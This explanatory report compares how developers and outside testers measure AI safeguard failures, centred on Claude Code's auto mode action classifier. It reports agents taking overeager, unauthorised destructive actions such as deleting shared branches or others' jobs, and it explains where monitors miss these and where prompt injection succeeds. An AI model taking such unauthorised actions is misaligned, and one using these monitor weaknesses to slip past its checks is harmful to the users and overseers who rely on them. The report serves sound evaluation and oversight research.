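# Why developer and adversarial third-party evaluations of AI safeguards diverge

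## What AI safeguards do and how their failures are counted

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. Companies that build AI models test their safeguards and publish the failure rates. Outside testers often find far higher rates for the same product, though sometimes lower ones. For example, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the safeguard in its coding tool, Claude Code, missed 17% of dangerous actions, while Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) put the figure at 81.0% in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Both figures can be correct, because a failure rate depends on what the tester counted and which cases the tester included.

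### Classifiers and action monitors

Developers usually stack several safeguards. For Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities, OpenAI combined training to refuse harmful requests, classifiers that run alongside the model, and later detection of misuse, according to *Path to Astra* (2026).

A classifier is a model, often smaller than the one it guards, that screens a request, an answer or an action and either blocks it or lets it through. Anthropic trains its "Constitutional Classifiers" on artificial examples that it generates from written rules. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a chemistry example in which the rules allow help with college homework but not with synthesising a Schedule 1 chemical (the most tightly controlled group under the Chemical Weapons Convention). When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 block a query, a less capable model may answer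 it instead, according to Anthropic's support pages.

An action monitor does a similar job for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using a browser. It reviews what the agent is about to do or has done, and can block or flag it. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command, and users approved nearly all of them. Its auto mode hands most of those decisions to a classifier. In one example from Anthropic, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete a batch of them. The monitor should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

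Nobody in that example wants to cause harm. The agent has taken an overeager action, which is a step taken in good faith that goes beyond what its user authorised. Testers need a different threat model for the person asking for a chemical weapon. A threat model is a description of who or what causes the harm, and with what knowledge, resources and aims.

### Miss rate and false positive rate

A safeguard meets harmful cases and harmless ones, and it can block or allow each. Suppose a tester gives a classifier 100 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, with these results:

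| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (caught) | 20 (missed) | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 (blocked by mistake) | 950 (rightly allowed) | 1,000 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the safeguard lets through, here 20 / (20 + 80) = 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks, here 50 / (50 + 950) = 5%.

Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither depends on how common harmful requests are, but the share of blocks that are mistakes does. If the same 100 harmful requests arrived among 100,000 harmless ones, the classifier would still miss 20, but it would block 5,000 harmless requests, and about 98% of all its blocks would be mistakes. Developers therefore work hard for false positive rates far below 1%. Anthropic reported as a drawback that its first Constitutional Classifiers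 raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and it reported 0.05% for the next version. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), gives that second figure as the share of all live traffic that the system flagged. That share includes any correct blocks, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%.

Many classifiers produce a score and block whatever scores above a threshold. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. For the same 1,100 requests, the results might look like this:

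| Threshold | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 150 | 5% | 15% |
| Medium | 20 | 50 | 20% | 5% |
| High | 45 | 5 | 45% | 0.5% |

The classifier is the same in all three rows. A miss rate published without its false positive rate is therefore nearly uninformative, because a safeguard can reach a miss rate of zero by blocking everything.

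Developers strike this balance differently. Cunningham and colleagues set the false positive rate first. For several of their experimental systems, they chose the threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and then measured how well the system withstood attack. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave more weight to avoiding misses. In its post on redeploying the model, Anthropic explained that it sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected this to frustrate legitimate users.

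In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, a fast first filter blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Having a slower classifier re-examine the flagged actions cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

### Attack success rate

Instead of either of these rates, many tests report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person or a model) counts as having reached their goal. Unlike a miss rate, which describes the safeguard alone, this rate also depends on the model behind the safeguard, because an attack succeeds only if the safeguard misses it and the model complies.

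The attack success rate with a classifier in place equals the rate without it multiplied by the classifier's miss rate on attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that make a model's safeguards fail) from 86% to 4.4%, which implies a miss rate of about 5% (4.4 / 86). If only 10% of the attacks had worked without a classifier, the same miss rate would have produced an attack success rate of about 0.5%, roughly a ninth of 4.4%, even though the classifier would have caught the same share of those attacks.

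Two results in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) show how widely measures of the same product can differ. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to redirect an agent from its user's task by planting instructions in content the agent reads. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode.

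The zero is weak evidence of how well the classifier works. In the same test with permission checks switched off, Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly every attack, and the average success rate was 0.09%. At that rate, 720 attempts would yield less than one success on average even without an action monitor, so the monitor had almost nothing to catch.

Attack success rates also depend on how many attempts an attacker gets at each goal, which reports do not always state.

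### Who runs the tests

Developers have the most to work with when they test their own safeguards, because they hold the logs and traffic data and control access to the model. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that this lets developers largely control what testers assess, who does the testing and what becomes public.

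A commissioned evaluator is an outside tester that the developer hires, as Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs. These evaluators can get early or privileged access, but Kalkar and colleagues warn that being paid by the company they test can create a conflict of interest. Developers commonly call this work "third-party" testing, a label that also covers testing by people with no tie to the company.

Ji and colleagues belong to that unaffiliated group. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such researchers bring independence, and expertise and approaches that a developer may lack. They generally see less of how the product works than the developer does. They also have incentives of their own, since a high failure rate draws more attention to a paper than a low one.

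Government institutes are the remaining kind of third-party evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has substantially less. It also estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise full-time in outside safety testing of the most advanced models. The institutes often work with the developers they examine. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tested biological-misuse safeguards together with OpenAI and Anthropic and reported dozens of vulnerabilities. CAISI has also held a large, more open competition to attack AI agents, which it described in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

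### What a measured rate estimates

When two of these testers publish different numbers, the first question is whether the numbers estimate the same thing, and only then which one is right. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) starts from that first question.

They borrow an example from medicine, an imaginary trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on standard care. Doctors use these results mainly as evidence about patients in general. The observed 65% is an estimate, and the quantity it is meant to capture, the survival rate in the wider population, is the estimand. If the researchers had followed the new-treatment group for two years and the standard-care group for three, the new treatment would have an advantage unrelated to how well it works, because more people survive two years than three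 whatever treatment they get. Enrolling more patients would make the result more precise, but it would still compare two-year survival with three-year survival.

No reasonable medical study would make that comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues show that published studies of AI attacks make its equivalent, and they trace the problem to estimands that nobody wrote down. In their account, three things define the estimand of an attack success rate:

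- a success criterion *s*, which settles what counts as undesirable behaviour;
- a goal distribution *D*, which describes the range of harmful goals and how often each occurs;
- a set of conditions *C*, which covers the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

The estimand, α, is then the probability that the system's response to a goal drawn from *D*, under conditions *C*, meets criterion *s*. The authors developed this definition for jailbreaks but note that it also applies to other kinds of AI evaluation. For an action monitor's miss rate, *s* would define which actions are dangerous, *D* would describe the tasks and the dangerous actions that arise in them, and *C* would specify the product version, its settings and any attacker's abilities.

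On this account, a comparison of two rates is meaningful when it meets two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the estimands. The two-year and three-year survival rates fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each test measures its own estimand accurately.

A test can lack validity because its cases do not match the stated goals. Chouldechova and colleagues re-read ten prompts that an earlier study had used as examples of violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly acceptable for two. A model that answered all ten would have scored a 100% failure rate, even though only one answer clearly broke the rules.

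It can also fail because of the judge. Suppose the judge recognises a share *t* of the attacks that really succeeded and mistakes a share *f* of the failed ones for successes. The rate it reports will then average

*t* × α + *f* × (1 − α).

In an example from the paper, attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each. On one system, it recognises 90% of successes (*t*) and counts 30% of failures as successes (*f*), so the reported rate is 60%. On the other, *t* is 76% and *f* is 16%, so the reported rate is 46%, 14 points lower even though the systems are equally safe. If *t* and *f* were the same for both systems, equally safe systems would get equal scores. A safer system would still score as safer as long as *t* exceeded *f*, but the difference would look smaller than it was.

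Ji and colleagues, who reported the 81.0% figure, make a version of the coherence argument about their own result. They built their test from tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the risk was deliberately left vague, and they attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to "a fundamentally different workload rather than a contradiction". In the terms above, the two tests drew on different goal distributions, which is enough to rule out reading the 64-point gap as an error by either side. The workload may not account for all of the gap, though, because the tests could also differ in what they counted as dangerous and in how much of the product they measured.

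## The Claude Code auto mode results side by side

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented case of this divergence. Between March and August 2026, Anthropic, two outside firms, a university team and an independent security researcher tested it and found failure rates ranging from zero to 81%.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team plan customers. At the time, users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Those who found the requests tiresome could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that takes work to maintain, or turn off the checks altogether. Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn them off.

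An action can take one of three routes:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that the user has approved in advance, although auto mode suspends any such rule that it recognises as broad enough to let arbitrary code run.
- The agent can write and edit files inside the project's own folder without review. Anthropic's reasoning is that users can check these edits through version control, the software that records each change to a project.
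- Everything else goes to a classifier. This includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests, file operations outside the project folder and the launching of further agents.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, works in two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

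Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the exact commands and requests the agent is trying to carry out. They do not receive the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because an attacker's planted instructions would arrive in them. Without them, the classifier sometimes lacks evidence it needs, such as when a user says "cancel my job" without naming one and the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

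When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's text and the tool results, it got worse at catching overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier has more than twenty default blocking rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting code or services without good reason, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Anything the agent chooses to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user.

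A separate probe scans content before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the content looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. A prompt injection test of auto mode therefore measures the probe, the classifier and the agent's own resistance together.

Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, such as an agent mistaking a shared resource for a temporary one. Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that some risky actions might still get through, for example when the user's intent was ambiguous.

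### Anthropic's first results

In March 2026 Anthropic published results on three sets of cases. To measure false positives, it ran the full classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' use of Claude Code, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of them.

The 17% miss rate comes from a much smaller set of 52 real overeager actions. Anthropic collected these from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic explained that the set is small because, for each case, Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

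A rate of 17% is about nine misses out of 52 cases. The first stage's 6.6% does not match any whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs, though Anthropic does not explain how it calculated the figure.

Anthropic also used the overeager cases to tune the classifier's first stage and to compare designs while building it. A system tends to do better on cases its designers worked with, so the classifier's result on new cases may be somewhat worse than 17%.

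For the third set, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send sensitive data to outside destinations, many of them disguised. The first stage missed 1.8% of them, and the full classifier missed 5.7%.

Anthropic called the 17% "the honest number". In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user might have asked for a proposed code change to be tidied up without mentioning the destructive step that the agent then took. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier in the session. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It judged auto mode substantially better than having no checks, but arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

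### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In April, Ji and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested the situation the launch announcement had warned about. They chose four routine maintenance tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files.

They wrote 32 requests for each task, 128 in all, by varying three things:

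- how explicit the instruction was, in four steps from a direct order to a remark that a job "could use attention";
- how many items the description could match, in four steps from one named item to a loose range;
- whether the items belonged to a low-risk or a high-risk part of the system.

Each test environment contained items the agent was allowed to touch alongside similar ones it was not. A fixed rule based on the ticket number, the owner and the part of the system determined which items were allowed. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers only that user's jobs under that ticket, but the agent might also find someone else's job with the same ticket number.

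The researchers ran each request once, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, in an isolated environment with simulated command-line tools. One session timed out before producing anything. The whole test cost $16.09. They then extracted every action that changed something and had a Claude Opus model judge, with the fixed rule in front of it, whether the action stayed within the permitted items. This gave 253 actions:

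| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Safe | 22 | 89 | 111 |

The miss rate is 81.0% (115 of 142), with a 95% confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. The false positive rate is 19.8% (22 of 111), about fifty times Anthropic's 0.4%. A different threshold alone could not have made both error rates higher than Anthropic's.

The file-deletion task accounts for 78 of the 115 misses, with a miss rate of 92.9%. The rate was 77.3% for branches, 75% for services (three of only four unsafe actions) and 53.1% for cluster jobs. Without the file-deletion task, the overall rate would have been 64%. Many of the file-deletion misses were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode never sends to the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review.

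Vaguer instructions did not clearly lead to more misses. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit wording, 72.7% for the second most explicit, and 87.8% for the vaguest. In the high-risk part of the system, the classifier blocked actions more often, which lowered its miss rate from 88.1% to 74.7% but raised its false positive rate from 9.2% to 34.8%.

Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with the permission checks switched off. The agent completed 38 of 128 tasks safely (29.7%) without the checks and 42 (32.8%) with auto mode. With a single run per request, chance could easily account for a difference of four tasks.

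The judging looks reliable enough to support the headline figure. A person independently labelled 50 of the actions and agreed with the model on 44. Reversing all six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. However, the test used only one agent model and four artificial environments, and its authors caution against extending the result to ordinary use.

Ji and colleagues mislabel Anthropic's 17%, repeatedly calling it a miss rate on "production traffic". The figure comes from the 52 curated actions. Those actions occurred in real sessions, but they do not show what share of the dangerous actions in everyday use gets through. The sample that resembles production traffic is the set of 10,000 employee tool calls, for which Anthropic reported only false positives. The mislabelling does not affect the researchers' own measurement or their attribution of the gap to a different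 workload.

### Comparisons with human approval

Anthropic published further results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its subscription plans. By then users were approving 97% of permission requests, and Anthropic set out to show that auto mode was at least as safe as a typical user clicking through them.

For one study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed an obviously dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's decision. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers blocked 143 of them (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

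Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding a human reviewer of this kind to auto mode would have stopped only 6 more commands, and 110 would have passed both. Testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

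The testers had no project at stake, so they may have approved commands more readily than developers guarding their own work. Knowing that they were being evaluated could instead have made them more cautious. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", whereas the March misses mostly concerned whether the user had consented. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, accepted on his weblog that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval but pointed to the 11% of commands that it would still have let through.

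Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales. The first measured how severe the harm was, with 7 meaning damage on the level of deleting rows from a live company database and 10 meaning irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

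Serious harm (7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. The difference held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Neither percentage is a miss rate, because each total includes sessions in which nothing dangerous happened. The percentages also don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, since they cover only flagged sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. If the safety systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, that alone would lower the auto mode percentage. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions.

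The August announcement gives no false positive rate to set beside the 89% or any of its other results.

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Two outside firms tested auto mode in cooperation with Anthropic. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks that covered general failures, data leaks and what Anthropic calls safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public.

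Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had withheld. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers the shared and withheld attacks together, so some of the improvement comes from attacks Anthropic had already seen. Anthropic warned against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

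Apollo Research's own account, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), contains no miss rates, so both percentages come from Anthropic's report. Neither company says who paid for the work. Apollo offers an oversight product for AI agents and invites other developers to ask for similar tests, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with developers. Its account does identify problems that remain hard for any action monitor, including what it means for a user to authorise an action. That problem was behind most of the March misses that Anthropic examined.

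The other firm, Trajectory Labs, ran the prompt injection test in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. In each of the test's 72 scenarios, a successful attack could cause irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, then ran them against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

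Each of the three models probably faced all 720 attempts. With permission checks switched off, the average success rate was 0.09%. That matches two successes in 2,160 attempts, whereas even one success in 720 would give 0.14%.

The same test covered Codex, OpenAI's competing coding tool, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time with its automatic review switched on and 19.03% with full access. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of the review feature, which could change the result. Both tools used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out any safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the Claude result but wanted more independent confirmation.

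Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that 60 to 80% of his prompt injection attempts against Opus 5 in auto mode had succeeded, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He ran three variants five times each. Anthropic told him that the behaviour was working as designed and, in his paraphrase, that auto mode exists for convenience and its "best-effort classifier" does not guarantee security. Rehberger described the results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Trajectory Labs had recorded no successes against Opus 5.

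### The results in one table

The table gives every result as a failure rate, apart from the comparison of flagged sessions.

| Tester | Who paid | Harm tested | Cases | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Anthropic | None (mistaken blocks) | 10,000 employee tool calls | Tool call | 0.4% blocked |
| Anthropic, March | Anthropic | Overeager actions | 52 real actions | Action | 17% missed |
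| Anthropic, March | Anthropic | Leaks of sensitive data | 1,000 synthetic attempts | Attempt | 5.7% missed |
| Ji and colleagues, April | No funder named | Actions beyond what the user authorised | 128 requests, leading to 253 actions | Action | 81.0% of unsafe actions missed, 19.8% of safe ones blocked |
| Apollo Research, July | Not stated | General failures, data leaks, safety-related threats | Synthetic attacks, number not published | Attack | 12% missed, then 7% after fixes |
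| Trajectory Labs, July | Anthropic | Prompt injection | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | Attempt | 0 of 720 succeeded |
| Anthropic, August | Anthropic | Clearly dangerous commands | 1,053 planted commands | Command | 11% missed by auto mode, 86.4% by human testers |
| Anthropic, August | Anthropic | Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested | Flagged sessions, number not published | Session | Found in 2.4% of auto mode sessions, 6.3% of manual ones |
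| Johann Rehberger, August | No funder named | Prompt injection | Three variants, five runs each | Run | 60 to 80% succeeded |

The 17% and the 81.0% are the most comparable figures in the table, since in both tests a cooperative user gave the agent a task and the agent went too far. Both also count single actions, but Anthropic's 52 came from separate, hand-picked incidents. Ji and colleagues counted every agent action that changed something, so one session could contribute several. For example, when auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent often retried them one at a time, which added to both the total and the number of mistaken blocks.

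### Which version each result describes

Auto mode changed considerably over these months. The March figures are for the classifier at launch, running on Sonnet 4.6. Ji and colleagues tested the product in April, when it had the same three routes for an action. The flagged sessions came from whatever versions people were using in May and June. Apollo's 12% figure is from before Anthropic's fixes to the classifier, and its 7% figure is from after them. Trajectory Labs used Claude Code version 2.1.205, the latest available on 17 July. Anthropic did not name a version for the study with paid testers. Rehberger's result is for auto mode with Opus 5 in August.

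The product has changed again since then. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and for some sessions Anthropic's servers carry out the review instead. When Claude Code itself sends an action for review, the classifier now also receives the project's file of standing instructions. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode, although the documentation still warns that it "does not guarantee safety".

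Some of the current rules address the cases that went wrong in the spring. To clear a block, a user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so a general request to tidy up should no longer count as consent. Another rule blocks commands on a shared cluster that would affect other people's jobs, which is close to one of the four tasks Ji and colleagues set. Edits inside the working folder still skip the classifier, except edits to a list of protected files. Neither the August announcement nor the documentation gives a new miss rate for overeager actions, so the effect of these changes on the 17% and 81.0% figures is unknown.

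## Which cases are put in front of the safeguard

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between the 17% and 81.0% miss rates to workload. The mix of cases in a test can change a miss rate by that much even when the safeguard stays the same.

### How the mix moves a miss rate

Suppose the harmful cases in a test fall into several types, such as blatant and ambiguous ones. Write *p*ₖ for the share of cases that belong to type *k*, and *m*ₖ for the safeguard's miss rate on that type. The overall miss rate is then

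*M* = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*m*ₙ.

As an illustration, take an imaginary action monitor that misses 5% of blatant cases and 70% of ambiguous ones:

| Mix of cases (illustrative) | Calculation | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% blatant, 20% ambiguous | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70% | 18% |
| 10% blatant, 90% ambiguous | 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 70% | 63.5% |

A real classifier's miss rate can vary widely from one type of harm to another. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems that screen prompts or answers, 24 of them on 100 clearly harmful prompts from each of 11 categories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, used as a classifier, missed 0.2% of the prompts about hacking and 33.4% of those about self-harm. Its overall miss rate was 10.5%, but the researchers chose to give every category equal weight in that figure. A mental health service whose harmful messages resembled the self-harm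 prompts would see a miss rate closer to a third.

The mix can even decide which of two products looks safer. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran two of Meta's classifiers on the same collection of prompts. LlamaGuard missed 2.6% of direct harmful requests and 71.1% of jailbreaks, while PromptGuard 2 missed 63.3% and 51.5%. On a mix of 80% direct requests and 20% jailbreaks, the formula gives LlamaGuard a miss rate of 16% and PromptGuard 61%. With 10% direct requests and 90% jailbreaks, LlamaGuard comes out at 64% and PromptGuard at 53%. (LlamaGuard also blocked more harmless prompts, 3.0% against 0.4%.)

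The mix of cases can explain only so much, because an overall miss rate always lies between the lowest and highest rates for the individual types. The lowest miss rate among Ji and colleagues' four tasks was 53.1%, so no reweighting of those tasks could bring the overall rate down to 17%. The cases within each task must also have been harder than Anthropic's, or the two tests differed in some other way.

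### Production traffic and noticed incidents

A random sample of production traffic automatically has the right mix of cases, at least for the users and period it covers. But harm is rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, and someone would have to review everything the safeguard allowed to find them all. Traffic is therefore much better suited to measuring false positives than misses, and Anthropic used its employees' tool calls only to measure false positives. Even then, employees' work may differ from customers'.

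Collecting known incidents takes less effort, but the set leaves out every harm that nobody noticed. Verification bias in medicine is a closely related problem. Suppose 100 patients have a disease and a quick test detects it in 80 of them. To confirm the diagnosis, doctors biopsy everyone who tests positive but only one in ten of those who test negative. They will find about 82 cases, the 80 that the test caught and 2 of the 20 that it missed. The test will appear to miss about 2% of cases when it misses 20%.

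The same thing happens to a safeguard's miss rate when people mostly investigate the cases it has blocked. It can also happen less directly, if people and the classifier both tend to overlook subtle cases. Anthropic's set of 52 noticed incidents would then contain too few of those cases, and 17% would underestimate the miss rate. Anthropic has published nothing that shows how large this effect is.

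Testing a safeguard only on noticed incidents can also make it look worse than it is. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier sold by the security company Sangfor. Sangfor learns of new categories of harm mainly from customers, such as a bank reporting that the classifier let through requests for help with gambling. A test set made only of such reports would contain only misses, so the version in use at the time would have a miss rate of 100%.

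Sangfor also searches its traffic for harms that no customer has reported, without relying on the classifier's verdicts. Its system measures how far each conversation is from the classifier's training data, groups the most distant ones and sends any group of at least 30 conversations to human reviewers. Ming and colleagues point out that using a second classifier to look for gaps would never reveal an attack that both classifiers miss. Their own method may also miss a harm that is rare or closely resembles the training data.

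### Synthetic cases and hard cases

Testers can generate as many synthetic cases of any type as they need with little effort, but these cases may resemble the data that trained the classifier, or text that the classifier's own model family would write. Waibl and colleagues found an example in their own benchmark. An uncensored model from the French company Mistral had written the synthetic prompts, and in the first run a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful prompts, well ahead of every other system.

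The researchers then had a different model paraphrase the 380 synthetic harmful prompts. The Mistral classifier's detection rate fell three points to 94%, and no other system's score changed materially. Only about a third of the harmful prompts had changed, so the classifier's detection rate on the synthetic ones must have fallen by roughly nine points. A developer that trains its classifier on synthetic examples runs a similar risk if it generates its test cases the same way.

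Synthetic cases are not always easy, however. *NodeSyn* (2026) describes a method for generating queries with more context and nuance. Guard classifiers missed these more often than they missed human-written queries or ordinary synthetic ones.

How clear-cut the cases are matters as much as who wrote them. Researchers may first try a new medical test on patients who are plainly ill and volunteers who are plainly healthy. The test then performs worse in a clinic, where many patients have early or mild disease and others have similar symptoms from a different cause. This effect is called spectrum bias. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left borderline content out of their moderation prompts, so their cases were clear-cut. The best system, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, missed 5.1% of the harmful prompts and blocked none of the 300 harmless ones.

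Other test sets consist of cases written to be hard. The people who write them choose what they expect a safeguard to get wrong, so the miss rate partly reflects how well they guessed. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports that a guardrail missed 31% of violations in a set of this kind, and warns that such results "should not be read as a production-traffic base rate". Hard cases are still the best way to find out what kinds of harm get through, but they don't show how often those kinds occur.

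### False positive rates depend on the mix too

The same formula applies to harmless cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's tests of classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier, the false positive rate was 0.3% on ordinary coding prompts, 14.1% on harmless security questions that resembled attacks, and 19.7% on longer security conversations that never turned malicious.

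Waibl and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GPT-5.2, which blocked 0.3% of plain harmless prompts but 7.5% to 32.4% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, depending on the dataset. They counted all of those blocks as mistakes, but a developer that wants to stop every jailbreak attempt, whatever the request inside it, would count many of them as correct.

A miss rate and a false positive rate describe the same workload only if the harmful and harmless cases come from the same setting. Suppose a security firm sends Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,000 requests, of which 10 are attacks. The model missed 8.6% of short attacks, so it would catch about nine of the 10. Its false positive rate on coding prompts was 0.3%, which would suggest about three mistaken blocks. But if the firm's harmless requests resembled the security questions in the test, the model would mistakenly block about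 140 of them, and 94% of all its blocks would be mistakes.

Anthropic's 0.4% comes from everyday work and its 17% from overeager actions, so the two figures don't describe the same kind of work. Work that leads to overeager actions also involves many legitimate deletions and cancellations, and the classifier may well block more than 0.4% of those. Ji and colleagues' false positive rate of 19.8% on tasks of this sort also suggests a higher rate.

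### Guard classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

Several companies release guard classifiers that others can place in front of their own chatbots. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy dropped the most, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

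Part of that difference comes from the mix of cases. The public set included 500 harmless prompts, compared with only 10 in the new set. A classifier that allows almost everything gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores much better on the public set even if it is equally poor at catching harmful prompts in both. Young's totals allow approximate miss rates to be calculated for the harmful prompts alone. These rates are ranges because Young doesn't report separate results for the 10 harmless new prompts.

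| Classifier | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Miss rate, public prompts | Miss rate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 10% | 64–71% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 16% | 56–63% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 18% | 50–57% |
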